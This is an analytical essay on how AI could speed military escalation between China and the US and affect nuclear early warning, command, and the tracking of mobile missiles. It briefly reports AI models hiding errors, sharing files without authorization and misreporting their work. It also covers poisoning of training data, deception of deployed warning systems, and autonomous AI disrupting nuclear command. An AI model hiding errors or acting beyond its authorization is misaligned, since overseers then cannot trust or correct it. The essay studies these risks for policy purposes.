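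Qi Haotian, a security scholar at Peking University, assesses the danger at each level of war in his military chapter of Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, an English-language collection from the Tsinghua center where Zhu worked. At the tactical level, Qi finds AI already widespread in weapons and support systems. He considers the risk there fairly limited, though a local loss of control could spread.

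At the theater level, where a regional command directs forces from several services, software can combine their intelligence and suggest how to distribute firepower. Qi thinks a battle this fast could escape commanders' control or "seduce" them, turning an isolated incident into a confrontation that is hard to contain. He says AI could be a "risk amplifier" as well as a force multiplier. The jammed drone would become a theater problem if the regional command's software reacted by putting every missile battery along the coast on alert.

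At the strategic level, Qi worries that leaders will rely too heavily on recommendations from AI, or from staff who use it, when the algorithms are biased or the data are flawed. He also worries that AI will weaken confidence in the ability to retaliate. He argues that the hardest problem is AI embedded at many points in a large system of people and machines, rather than a machine "controlling the button." A leader could make every nuclear decision in person and still rely on an estimate that software had shaped several steps earlier.

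Qi gives no example of AI causing a clash to escalate, and there may not be one yet. His chapter is also partly an appeal to Americans for cooperation. It came out in June 2026, a month after the two governments agreed to resume official talks on AI. But PLA authors have described the risk to Chinese readers in similar terms for years, so his account probably isn't just diplomacy.

### Ninety cycles during one phone call

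To support their claim about lost time, Ding and Jiang write that a Carnegie Mellon University team, with the American military's support, cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. They use this to explain why commanders in a crisis may hand authority to AI. They cite a 2020 article by Lee Hudson in *Aviation Week & Space Technology*. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army's Ambitious Demo Links Weapons On Future Battlefield*, apparently the online version, has nearly the same sentence, but the experiment it describes had nothing to do with crisis decisions.

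The experiment was Project Convergence, a six-week live test that the US Army ran in the Arizona desert in 2020. In one trial, an AI program identified a target in satellite images, and a second program recommended which weapon should fire. Operators approved its choice, and a cannon fired at the target 40 kilometers away. C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) reported Army officials' claim that the time from collecting the sensor data to ordering a weapon to engage had fallen from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, depending on the quality of the network. General John Murray, who led the Army command in charge of the project, measured to the moment the artillery opened fire and also put the time at "less than 20 seconds", according to Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*.

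The 20 seconds therefore covers finding a target on a test range and matching a gun to it. Nobody had to decide whether to start or widen a war, and a person still approved the shot.

The result was also fragile. Breaking Defense (2020) reported that the system was only partially automated, and Murray called its components "very immature technologies". Engineers rewrote the software on the spot to keep it working. In another trial, a drone lost its communication link and missed the target. The general running the experiment called the target-recognition software "brittle". Roque (2020), who attended the final demonstration for the defense publisher Janes, reported multiple misfires.

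Still, the figure helps illustrate how faster targeting would affect a crisis. Suppose aides in Beijing and Washington need 30 minutes to arrange a call between their leaders. At 20 minutes per cycle, a unit could finish one targeting cycle and be halfway through the next before the leaders spoke. At 20 seconds per cycle, it could finish 90, and the leaders would be discussing a situation that had changed many times since their staffs briefed them.

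The figure of 90 cycles in the half hour is based on a unit that always has another target and never waits to see what it hit. The Army's cannon crew got its order so quickly that the shell took longer to land than the whole process of ordering the shot. If a shell needs two minutes to land and the crew waits for the result, each cycle takes 140 seconds, and about 13 fit into the half hour. With the old 20-minute process, the same crew would manage only one. But a force with a hundred guns could run many cycles at once and easily pass 90.

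The 2026 war between the United States and Iran allows a rough check. Singer mentions a military analysis that called it a "90-second war", after the length of the cycle in which Iranians brought out hidden missiles or drones and American drones tried to destroy them. Twenty such cycles fit into 30 minutes. He also reports that American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, an average of seven or eight every half hour. Both rates are well below 90 per half hour but far above what a staff taking 20 minutes per target could manage one at a time.

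The war lasted months, so the fast cycles did not keep leaders from deliberating. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the war is weak evidence of how leaders would behave if fighting threatened a nuclear force.

Dong Ting, another contributor to the volume by Xiao and colleagues, recalls that one message from Khrushchev to Kennedy during the Cuban Missile Crisis took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode. Both governments considered the delay dangerous, even though forces then moved by ship and staffs planned on paper, and in 1963 they set up a hotline.

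### Whether leaders could slow it down

The simplest objection is that leaders can order their forces to slow down. Singer thinks it very unlikely that any government will let a machine decide on nuclear war, because political leaders don't give up the most important decision of their lives. He notes that China's leaders want AI to help them direct operations from Beijing. He also cites a study of more than 9,000 PLA requests for AI-related proposals, none of them for software to make nuclear decisions. Horowitz argues similarly that leaders dislike limiting their own options when a conflict could escalate.

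This is persuasive about launching nuclear weapons, but less so about shooting at drones, jamming radars or sinking a patrol boat. A government might well delegate such actions to AI, and the spiral in the Chinese argument begins with them. Singer himself thinks that AI makes humans more likely to start a nuclear war.

Much depends on how risky it is to pause. If one side holds its fire for half an hour and the other doesn't, the side that waited may lose the ships it was trying to protect, so each government would want the other to stop first. Pausing is much less risky if forces can move out of range, or if automated defenses keep shooting down incoming missiles while people decide about everything else. A rule that lets only defenses act automatically could stop the escalation early, although the jamming in the reef example shows how hard it can be to say what counts as defense.

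Singer presents China's preference for central command as a safeguard, but it could also make a pause harder. If local officers must wait for orders from Beijing, the machines will not start a war without permission, though an order to stop may also arrive late.

Qi proposes a communication channel that officials would use only to find out whether a dangerous anomaly involving AI is real or faked and whether it is spreading, not to settle a crisis or assign blame. He suggests a short form that either side could fill in with the time, the affected sector, how confident the sender is about who caused the anomaly and what the sender has done to contain it. Officials could probably exchange the form in much less than half an hour. The channel would still depend on China answering, which its military refused to do over the balloon in 2023.

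A second objection is Horowitz's argument that software could recognize an attack sooner and give leaders more time to think about the response. Ding and Jiang similarly recommend that China use AI to improve its early-warning and command systems, because this would lengthen the time for decisions and reduce misjudgment. They don't explain why similar American software wouldn't have the same benefit.

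AI could give commanders more time or less. If a missile needs ten minutes to reach a ship and the crew spends six identifying it, the captain has four minutes to decide. Software that identifies the missile in one minute gives the captain nine. But if the enemy's own software lets it find the ship and fire from closer in, so that the missile arrives in five minutes, the captain has only four again. AI therefore adds time only if it shortens identification by more than it shortens the missile's flight, and neither Horowitz nor Ding and Jiang measure this.

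Singer also worries about this race, and cites maneuvering hypersonic weapons as an example. They can get much closer before anyone detects them, which he says cuts the time for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. But these weapons would shorten warning even with simple guidance software, so the example is only partly about AI. Horowitz thinks AI differs from other fast technology because people under time pressure may also let it make judgments for them.

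Horowitz also warns that even before any machines fight each other, a government may fear losing a conventional war so quickly that it has no time to think about nuclear weapons. It might then adopt launch on warning or authorize commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. He counters that nuclear war plans already assume that things have gone badly and time is short. China's no-first-use pledge should reduce the pressure further, as long as conventional attacks spare its nuclear forces.

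Finally, militaries are wary of tools that don't work. Horowitz writes that they test their systems strictly, and that doubts about validating AI in critical systems are already slowing its adoption in the American military. He cites survey research, now almost a decade old, in which soldiers calling for air support preferred a plane with a pilot to an equally capable drone. Zhu acknowledged this objection in 2021 but replied that AI had entered military use anyway, along with its defects. The Chinese authors in Bresnick's *Roadblocks* report give both sides some support. They distrust AI they can't verify, but they also complain that the PLA's testing and evaluation are not rigorous enough.

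Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, trust it too little after accidents, and eventually learn what it can do. He considers the first period the most dangerous, especially if people are enthusiastic enough to put a system into service while it still has serious flaws. He also says there is not yet enough evidence to settle whether AI will make nuclear war more likely.

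The same military can show both the caution that Horowitz describes and the overtrust that worries Ding and Jiang. The officials who buy a system can be skeptical and take years to approve it, while the officers who use it every day can stop checking it within weeks. At Yuma, the engineers who knew the software's weak points sat beside the soldiers using it, but a crew on a reef or a ship would know mainly that the software had been right so far.

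## AI in nuclear warning and command: false alarms, deception and cyberattack

Chinese writers also worry that AI could give bad information to the people who control nuclear weapons. This danger is more direct than an out-of-control fight between drones and jammers, which can stay conventional. The AI would be part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the warning sensors, communication links and procedures through which leaders control nuclear forces. Yuan (2026) writes that nuclear-armed states are already integrating AI into NC3.

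Between an enemy launch and retaliation, people must sort sensor data, judge whether the alarm is real, draft options for the leader, and relay the leader's order to missile crews. AI could do part of each job while a person still made the final decision. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement leaves most of these uses open.

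China reveals little about its chain of command. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) relies heavily on a 2024 study for the US-based China Aerospace Studies Institute. According to that study, the Central Military Commission holds nuclear authority and would probably send a nuclear order straight to the launch units, bypassing the joint command running the wider campaign. Radars and satellites would supply the warning. *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture* (Logan and Saunders, 2025) concludes that China now has all the elements of a rudimentary launch-on-warning posture.

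Much of the Chinese argument about AI in nuclear warning and command comes from a few texts with no official standing. Two are 2021 journal articles, one by analysts at the National University of Defense Technology in *Information Security and Communications Privacy* and the other in the *Journal of Intelligence*. The *PLA Daily* ran an opinion piece on 20 July 2021. In April 2025 Zhang Gaosheng, a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, the foreign ministry's think tank, wrote about the subject for The Paper, a Shanghai news site.

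Alex Lewis Richter, a student at UC Berkeley, summarized all four articles in June 2025 for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organization. Zhang Gaosheng's article is the most recent and the most pessimistic. He argued that integrating AI into NC3 would raise the risk of nuclear escalation in several ways, including through miscalculation and weaknesses in the systems themselves. The 2021 authors saw greater potential benefits in the integration.

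### Sorting what the sensors pick up

According to the *Journal of Intelligence* article, commanders may receive so much information about an enemy's actions that they can't make a quick and informed decision. AI could screen the data as it arrives and improve its quality. Another Chinese analyst, writing on The Paper in 2024, said that people can no longer keep up with the number of satellite images when they try to track stealth aircraft. Chinese authors whom Su and Yuan translated hope that software will compare several kinds of intelligence at once to recognize a nuclear attack faster and more reliably.

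AI warning systems learn from examples, and there are very few examples of nuclear attack. Ding and Jiang argue that with so little training data, a system can't learn the patterns properly, does badly on unfamiliar cases, and may misread a tense situation. A Chinese observer in the Jamestown Foundation survey makes the same point and adds that access to the existing data is limited.

Training data can be hard to get because it is secret or because the event it would record is rare. Secrecy was a problem for scientists at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, who built an AI system that tells real warheads from decoys in arms-control inspections. According to The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025), one of their three main hurdles was training and testing the system on sensitive nuclear data, including the specifications of real warheads. For missile warning, the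 problem is rarity. No country has ever fired a salvo of nuclear missiles at another, so even engineers with access to secret data have no recording of one and must rely on test launches, space launches and simulations.

The shortage is also uneven, which Ding and Jiang don't mention. Warning sensors constantly detect harmless events, so engineers can measure fairly well how often the software raises a false alarm. They can only estimate how often it would catch a real attack, particularly one the enemy had disguised.

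### Judging whether an alarm is real

Chinese strategists are most hopeful about AI in nuclear warning. The 2021 journal article predicted that AI would help separate false warnings from real ones, giving leaders more time to respond. Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that more reliable early warning would reduce misjudgment. According to Saalman's summary, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argued more broadly in a 2018 report from the Tsinghua center that better reconnaissance gives leaders more credible information when nuclear-armed countries distrust each other and can't guess each other's intentions. Western analysts share the hope that AI will give leaders more time, but Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) also warns about false positives, or alarms raised when there is no attack.

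Some Chinese writers think AI would make false alarms harder to stop. Su and Yuan quote one who says that many countries have already automated part of their warning and command systems, and that people will find it difficult to block a mistaken alert from an "intelligent" warning system. The *PLA Daily* writer cited false alarms in 1980 and 1983 as reasons not to build automatic retaliation systems.

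Pacific Research Institute's *In the Age of AI, Will Machines Start a Nuke War?* retells the story of a Soviet false alarm in 1983. On 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a warning center south of Moscow when the system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov decided that the alarm was false. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for rockets. The story supports keeping people in charge, as writers usually argue, but better software might have recognized the sunlight, and a more obedient officer might have reported an attack.

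Even very good warning software would produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose one in every million events a system screens is a real attack, and the rest are harmless events such as space launches, wildfires and glints of sunlight. The system catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless events. Out of a million events, it will almost certainly flag the one attack, but also about 1,000 harmless events, so about one alarm in a thousand is real.

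Catching every attack would hardly change this, because harmless events cause nearly all the alarms. For even half of the alarms to be real, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one in a thousand to about one in a million. To be 95% sure they had done so, they would need to observe about three million harmless events without a false alarm.

A second system helps much more, provided it makes different mistakes. The table uses the same invented numbers and assumes the two systems' errors are unrelated.

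| Rule for raising the alarm | Attacks missed | False alarms per million events | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 1 in 100 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Two systems, and both must agree | about 1 in 50 | about 1 | about 1 in 2 |
| Two systems, and either is enough | 1 in 10,000 | about 2,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |

Requiring both systems to agree removes nearly all the false alarms but doubles the chance of missing an attack. Accepting a warning from either system almost guarantees that an attack gets noticed but doubles the number of false alarms. A military that fears a missed attack more than an accidental war will lean toward accepting either warning, while one with the opposite priority will lean toward requiring both.

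The chance that an alarm is real also depends on the political situation. In a severe crisis, officers may believe that one event in a thousand is an attack, rather than one in a million. If they are right, about half of the single system's alarms are real, even though the sensors have not changed. But if they have misread the crisis, they will greatly overestimate the chance that an alarm is real.

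The American military has a version of the stricter rule, called dual phenomenology. Two kinds of sensor, usually an infrared satellite and a radar, must confirm an incoming ballistic missile before the United States would retaliate. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, a 2026 follow-up to the Jamestown survey, Richter and Tom note that China has built both kinds of sensor and could adopt the same rule, but they think it probably hasn't.

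They base this mainly on Chinese research into sensor fusion, in which software merges measurements from several sensors into one result. People linked to the PLA's Korla missile test complex in Xinjiang designed such a system to recognize ballistic missiles faster and automatically. Other PLA-affiliated researchers used neural networks for similar work in 2017 and 2018. Fusion reduces the effect of any one sensor's errors and keeps working if one fails. But an officer who sees only the merged result may not be able to tell whether the radar and the satellite each detected a missile, or whether one detected it very clearly and the other detected little. A fused system is closer to the first row of the table, with better numbers, than to the second.

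The papers are weak evidence of what the Chinese military would do. Richter and Tom acknowledge that fusion doesn't rule out a two-source rule and outsiders can't judge the matter with high confidence. A military is also unlikely to publish its rules for confirming an attack in an engineering journal. The papers do show that Chinese engineers are trying to solve the false-alarm problem by improving the software.

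### Drafting options and relaying orders

Once leaders accept that an alarm is real, they need options for responding. Scholars writing in 2021 expected AI to suggest responses to both nuclear and non-nuclear threats. Ding and Jiang are more worried that the software could misjudge an attack. Countries use some of the same installations for conventional and nuclear forces, and a program may not interpret the political and strategic situation well enough to tell an ordinary conventional attack from an attempt to destroy nuclear forces. If it confused the two, it would recommend a response to the wrong kind of attack.

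China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and Kristensen and colleagues estimate that there is only about one nuclear warhead for every three launchers. An American program that classified every DF-26 on the move as nuclear would be wrong most of the time, while one that classified them all as conventional might recommend bombing launchers that were part of China's nuclear deterrent. Acton argues in *Is It a Nuke?* that such confusion could be more dangerous before a launch than after it, partly because it can last much longer and gives governments time to act on it. He adds that mistaking a nuclear weapon for a conventional one can raise the risk of escalation only before launch.

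Chinese writers describe the reverse problem with American weapons. Richter and Tom cite an expert who wrote in the *Global Times*, a Communist Party tabloid, in 2022 that once a Tomahawk cruise missile is in the air, it is virtually impossible to tell whether its warhead is nuclear. The expert thought this might force countries to consider using nuclear weapons preemptively. More computing power won't settle the question if the nuclear and conventional versions look alike to every sensor.

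A leader may also not believe an AI system's warning. Lu Chuanying, former head of a research center on cyberspace governance, wrote in 2025 that the opacity of AI in nuclear control systems would make people doubt its decisions in an emergency. One author in the collection by Su and Yuan thinks humans are unlikely to follow an instruction if the system can't explain it. The opposite problem, commanders trusting machines too much, could occur in the same command post. Officers could accept routine classifications for years and then doubt a warning of incoming missiles, with no time left to check it. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) reports a similar mix of views among Western scholars. Many who think AI in nuclear command would be destabilizing also see possible gains, such as better early warning.

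China may have the most to gain from using AI to relay the order. A country that plans to absorb a nuclear attack before retaliating has to reach its surviving crews over a damaged network. Authors translated by Su and Yuan hope that AI will protect the links from jamming and intrusion and let the network repair itself. They say little about what could go wrong, though Ding and Jiang mention that an enemy could interfere with the instructions sent over such links.

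Kania wrote in the Nautilus Institute's *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges* that some new technologies could make China more confident in its NC3, which might be stabilizing, but she warned that complex, untested technology could increase the risk of miscalculation.

Ding and Jiang condemn the American military for letting AI into this chain, but their evidence varies in quality. They cite a 2018 remark by General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, that AI would have an important role in the next generation of nuclear command. They also describe American experiments in which AI helped predict the movements of submarines and missiles that might carry nuclear warheads. Their third example, an upgrade to the system that passes emergency orders to Air Force units, has little to do with AI. They say it gave the system modern data storage and memory, and the two articles they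 cite for it are a 2013 trade notice about a contract and a 2020 announcement of a new building.

They nevertheless want China to use AI in its own warning and command systems to gain time. If that works, some American uses of AI in NC3 could make China safer too, because an American president with more time and better information is less likely to launch by mistake.

### Poisoned data and forged leaders

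An enemy can try to make the software produce errors. Ding and Jiang list forged radar signals, jammed communications and misleading sensor data, and say these could even lead a system to launch an unnecessary nuclear attack. The more plausible danger is that a human leader would act on false information from the system, because a launch by the system itself would require giving it the authority to launch, which neither government says it wants.

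Chinese authors describe two kinds of deception. The first happens during training, when an enemy or a third party "contaminates" the data from which the software learns, so that it sorts things wrongly from the beginning. An author in the collection by Su and Yuan particularly worries about this because nobody can easily check a warning system's results against the real world. The *PLA Daily* writer describes deceiving a system that is already in use. An enemy who knows how the system weighs information can show it some things and hide others until it draws the wrong conclusion, even if its training data was good. An operator can guard against the first kind by controlling where the training data comes from. Guarding against the second requires a source of information that the enemy doesn't know about or can't reach.

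The 2021 article in *Information Security and Communications Privacy* also discussed deepfakes, convincing recordings fabricated by AI. It described a scenario in which someone leaks forged video or audio of a senior civilian or military leader to another country's intelligence service. The forgery would only have to fool a few analysts for a few hours. In a Taiwan crisis, for example, a fake recording of an American general discussing a strike on Chinese missile bases could arrive just as the bases went on alert.

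Intelligence services normally look for a second source before they believe a dramatic recording, for the same reason that a missile warning should be checked against a second sensor. A forgery is most likely to be believed when other evidence already points the same way. Deepfakes could also make people doubt real recordings. If a president broadcast a genuine message of restraint, the other government's experts might suspect it was fake. A secure phone line would help with that, provided the other government answered.

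China might not want to give up deception entirely. In their 2018 report, Chen and Zhu suggested that countries worried about their retaliatory forces could attack an enemy's detection devices, use AI to generate misleading data, or practice strategic deception. They recognized that these measures could also cause accidental escalation and misjudgment. Seven years later, Ding and Jiang proposed that China and the United States consider agreeing not to mount adversarial attacks on each other's nuclear AI. The two ideas are hard to combine, because if American software helps to find Chinese mobile missiles, fooling it protects China's deterrent. Chinese commanders would probably want to know whether the agreement covered that software.

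### Cyberattacks and the missing culprit

According to the analysts at the National University of Defense Technology, AI could let an attacker "paralyze" nuclear weapons systems very quickly, which could increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons in a crisis. The victim would have little time to detect the attack, issue a warning and work out who was responsible. The analysts consider the danger greatest for a country with a launch-on-warning posture.

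Suppose that part of China's warning network stops working during a confrontation with the United States. The cause could be a breakdown, criminals or the start of an American first strike, and investigators may need weeks to find out which. A country whose forces can survive an attack can wait for at least some of the findings, but one that plans to fire before enemy warheads land has only minutes to decide.

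Another Chinese author, quoted by Su and Yuan, calls the combination of AI, cyberattack and nuclear weapons a "new trinity" and says autonomous software could protect a nuclear command system as well as attack one. Huang Zhong (2020) of Guangdong University of Foreign Studies argued in *智能武器：国际权力斗争的新动力* (roughly, "Intelligent weapons: a new driver of international power struggles") that intelligent weapons would make nuclear crises riskier to manage and add new risks to the daily handling of nuclear weapons. Chinese experts cite American efforts under George W. Bush and Barack Obama to sabotage North Korea's nuclear program by cyberattack as a precedent, according to the Jamestown Foundation survey.

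The *Journal of Intelligence* paper recommended more redundancy in networks, defenses tailored to each facility, and infrastructure that outsiders find harder to map. These ordinary precautions would help against any attacker, with or without AI, and reduce the need to identify the attacker immediately. Some Chinese authors expect AI to help countries find weaknesses in their own systems too, which could lead to a long contest between attackers and those repairing the flaws.

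In 2021 the third parties of concern were terrorists and other outsiders who might use AI to set nuclear powers against each other. By 2026 they also included AI systems that act without orders. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *专家警告AI或干扰核指挥 促美中建立防范机制* (roughly, "Experts warn AI could interfere with nuclear command and urge US–China safeguards"), Chinese and American security experts warned about such systems in September 2026. They said that if one disrupted a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, Washington and Beijing might have only minutes to judge whether the other government had attacked. The experts proposed red lines around nuclear systems, human control over cyberattacks with major effects, and a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI.

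The same article reported that OpenAI had begun publishing accounts of unexpected behavior by its models. Some models had hidden errors, shared files without authorization, or invented instructions while summarizing their work. None of these incidents involved nuclear systems, but they make an attack that no government ordered easier to imagine than it was in 2021.

In a commentary the following month, *防止一场人工智能世界大战* (roughly, "Preventing an AI world war"), Yang Song and Zhang Huyue argued that the two governments may be unable to tell whether harm from AI was deliberate. Repeated incidents might teach them restraint, but the same uncertainty could also invite retaliation, or let a government attack on purpose and blame its software. A hotline is useful for preventing retaliation over an accident. A government that attacked on purpose could also use it to lie, though even then the victim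 would learn that the attacker doesn't want a war over the incident.

### Missed attacks or false alarms

In 2018 Lora Saalman claimed that Chinese experts on military AI worried mostly about false negatives, meaning attacks that a warning system misses. American analysts did not share that emphasis. She based the claim on a preliminary review of 904 Chinese-language writings, described in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Saalman, in *Fear of False Negatives*). The claim made sense because China had a small arsenal and could lose most of its ability to retaliate in one undetected attack.

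Her sample may explain some of the result, because much of what she read came from engineers at weapons institutes, military academies and defense companies who were trying to improve existing equipment. An engineer designing a missile's homing sensor worries first about missing the target and isn't responsible for preventing false alarms about nuclear war.

Chinese specialists in early warning do study false alarms. Researchers at the PLA's Air Force Early Warning Academy published a paper in 2019 on what causes them in infrared satellites and another in 2020 on how to suppress them. In 2021, three other researchers proposed reducing them by combining several scans. These papers don't refute Saalman, though, because a sensor that raises fewer false alarms can run at a more sensitive setting, which also helps an engineer who is afraid of missing something.

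People who write about strategy are a better test, and they now worry mostly about false alarms. The *PLA Daily* writer of 2021 warned about them, as did the author whom Su and Yuan quote on intelligent warning. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel at the Tsinghua center, argued in 2024 that false alarms would become more likely if all the major powers raised the readiness of their nuclear forces. He was criticizing Biden's nuclear policy, but Richter and Tom think he was indirectly criticizing China's as well. Ding and Jiang warn that under a launch-on-warning policy, a technical fault or mistaken report could set off a launch. The worry is older than Saalman's article. The Carnegie Endowment (2015), an American think tank, had already described how a false alarm from an imperfect Chinese warning system could lead to nuclear war.

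Military doctrine and practice fit her claim much better. The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* from the PLA National Defense University stresses rapid response and calls for land-based missiles to be on high alert, and Richter and Tom found very little in it about false alarms. They also report, citing a November 2025 publication from the US National Defense University, that a Rocket Force research director won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. They don't say which measures, and some may have been pointless, but praising their removal is odd if accidental launch is the main worry.

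Saalman's claim therefore still describes the PLA's published priorities better than the views of Chinese strategists. The strategists' warnings may also be partly meant for foreign readers, who are more likely to see Zhou's articles than a paper on infrared satellites, though this wouldn't apply to the *PLA Daily*, whose readers are mainly Chinese soldiers. None of these texts shows whether China would act on one sensor or require two to agree, which matters more than how often authors mention each kind of error. Richter and Tom list three signs that would point to stronger safeguards in China: fused data that only advises or supports the decision, separate software to assess each type of sensor, and more talk from leaders about the risk of false alarms. They have seen few of these signs so far.

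## Using AI to find mobile missiles

AI could help an enemy destroy missiles before anyone fires them. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University described this danger in *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence*, an essay in SIPRI's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), a collection of East Asian views that Saalman edited. She wrote that software combining sensor data and recognizing targets automatically might seriously weaken the survivability of nuclear forces. She thought China and Russia were most exposed because they relied mainly on mobile intercontinental missiles, but wrote that such software was still extremely difficult to develop.

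China depends less on truck-mounted missiles than it did in 2019 because it has built many silos since then. But outsiders know where the silos are, so concealment still mainly protects the trucks.

An American military that could find China's missile trucks would gain "damage limitation", the ability to destroy most of an enemy's nuclear weapons before it uses them and so reduce the harm it can do. Glaser and Fetter (2016) wrote that the question of whether the United States should preserve and improve this ability against China was central to US nuclear strategy but had received little public attention.

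### How a mobile missile survives

Concrete and steel protect a missile in a silo, but a missile on a truck has little protection against even a fairly distant nuclear explosion, so its crew has to keep the enemy from knowing where it is. They can keep moving, hide underground or travel among decoys.

Movement, tunnels and decoys each have a weakness. Moving a launcher makes old photographs of it useless but exposes it to cameras and radar. Satellites cannot photograph a launcher inside a mountain, but the tunnel stays in one place, and an attacker who knew which one the crew was using could try to collapse its entrances. Crews are therefore safest with many tunnels and no regular timetable. Decoys add to the attacker's work only if they look real. If China sent out three convincing decoys with every launcher, an attacker would have to strike all four vehicles to be sure of destroying the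 real one.

How much AI would help an attacker also depends on whether the missile crews have left their bases. *China's Military Calls for Putting Its Nuclear Forces on Alert* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2015) described a force of about 250 warheads hidden in tunnels and military installations, some of which would survive an attack. Most warheads are still in storage in peacetime, so a surprise attack would target garrisons and storage sites, which don't move. In a crisis, leaders could order the crews out, but image-analysis software could detect dozens of heavy vehicles leaving their garrisons.

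### What an attacker has to do

To destroy a launcher on the road, an attacker must detect a possible launcher, identify it, track it and hit it before it drives away. A failure at any of these steps can save the launcher.

| Step | Work that AI can speed up | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Scanning images and signals for unusual objects or changes | A sensor in the right place, with a clear view |
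| Identify | Comparing an object's shape, heat and radio signals with those of known launchers | Sharp images, and real examples from which the software can learn |
| Keep track | Matching sightings from different sensors and predicting routes | Frequent looks, or an aircraft that can stay overhead |
| Strike in time | Choosing a weapon, passing on coordinates and guiding the weapon in its last seconds | A weapon near enough and fast enough, and someone's decision to use it |

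Weather and terrain mostly affect how well an attacker can detect and track mobile missiles. Clouds block ordinary cameras. Imaging radar works through cloud and at night, but it can't see into tunnels, and steep mountains hide some valleys from it.

Ding and Jiang expect AI to greatly improve the first three steps. They write that software could automatically classify silos and other nuclear sites, detect abnormal activity in huge amounts of data, and help predict, track and aim at launch platforms.

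Jia Zifang, then a lecturer at China Foreign Affairs University, and Wang Dong of Peking University had already described a limit to this in 2020. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (roughly, "How AI affects the form of war, and its strategic significance"), published in the Beijing-based *Journal of International Studies*, Jia and Wang (2020) argue that AI can process only the signals that sensors receive, so better software won't help if a sensor receives nothing. They add that software for tracking nuclear forces also has too little data and can be deliberately misled.

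### Why minutes matter

Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher, which then drives off at 60 km/h in an unknown direction. After 30 minutes it can be anywhere within 30 kilometers, an area of about 2,800 square kilometers. After 15 minutes it can be anywhere within 15 kilometers, an area of about 700 square kilometers. Halving the delay cuts the search area to a quarter because the area grows with the square of the distance.

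A heavy missile truck mostly has to stay on firm roads, which reduces the area an attacker has to search. If there is one kilometer of suitable road for every ten square kilometers of land, the attacker has to search about 280 kilometers of road after 30 minutes and about 70 after 15. An attacker who already knew which roads the crews preferred would have even less to search.

A nuclear-armed attacker could skip the search and bombard the whole area. Suppose one warhead wrecks any launcher within 5 kilometers of the explosion, an area of about 79 square kilometers. Covering the 30-minute circle for a single truck would take at least 36 warheads, and the 15-minute circle at least nine. A conventional bomb that must land within 50 meters can't be used this way. Either the attacker has to know where the truck is when the bomb arrives, or the bomb has to find the truck itself. This is why Cai's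 list of worrying technologies includes AI guidance in a weapon's final approach.

AI helps less when the other steps in an attack take longer. Suppose that analysts need ten minutes to find the launcher in an image, and that sending the image, approving an attack and flying the weapon to the target take another 20. Software that finds the launcher in one minute cuts the total from 30 minutes to 21 and the search area by about half. If the other steps take an hour, the same software cuts the area by only about a quarter. An attacker with slow or distant weapons therefore gains much less from fast image analysis than one with missiles nearby.

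### What the American programs show

For evidence of what American tracking can do, Ding and Jiang rely mainly on three American publications, which involve very different tasks.

Austin Long and Brendan Green's 2015 article *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* gives the most detailed account of the sensors that stealth drones drop in secret. As Ding and Jiang describe it, a fusion system processes the sensors' data in real time to update pictures of mobile-missile sites and patrol patterns. If this works, it solves much of the tracking problem, because roadside sensors can collect data between satellite passes. It would also show the attacker which roads and tunnels the crews use, which would shrink the search area before a war began.

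Ding and Jiang offer this as an example of AI in American nuclear reconnaissance, but they describe a network of sensors with software that merges the data, and don't say what AI does in it. The article is two years older than Project Maven, the Pentagon effort to analyze large amounts of video automatically, which began in April 2017. It is better evidence that American tracking of mobile missiles doesn't depend on recent AI than that AI has transformed it. Ding and Jiang also don't say which adversary the United States has used the method against, or how many launchers it found.

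The second publication, a 2017 report in *Popular Mechanics*, does involve AI. It describes a University of Missouri team that trained deep-learning software to spot suspected Chinese air-defense missile sites in high-resolution satellite images. The launch pads and access roads at these fixed sites normally stay in place, so it doesn't matter much if an image is several days old. The work shows that software can do some of the detection over large areas, but the team didn't have to follow a vehicle or tell a launcher from a decoy.

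Still, finding air-defense sites could indirectly help an attacker find launchers. An attacker who wants drones to stay above the launchers has to destroy or avoid the batteries that would shoot them down. Ding and Jiang don't make this connection, and they discuss the Missouri work under conventional reconnaissance.

The third is Phil Stewart's June 2018 Reuters report, "Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program to Find Hidden Nuclear Missiles". Ding and Jiang summarize it as saying that the American military was using AI to predict nuclear missile launches and had several other classified projects to protect the country from nuclear attack. Predicting a launch doesn't necessarily mean finding the launcher, since unusual activity at a base might show that a launch was likely without showing where any truck had gone. The report is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted this ability and was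 paying for research, but outsiders can't judge from a secret program's existence how well it works.

Jia and Wang mention a test in December 2020, when the US Air Force let an AI system control the radar on a U-2 spy plane during a simulated reconnaissance mission. This could matter for finding mobile launchers, because a radar wastes less time on empty ground when software directs where it looks next.

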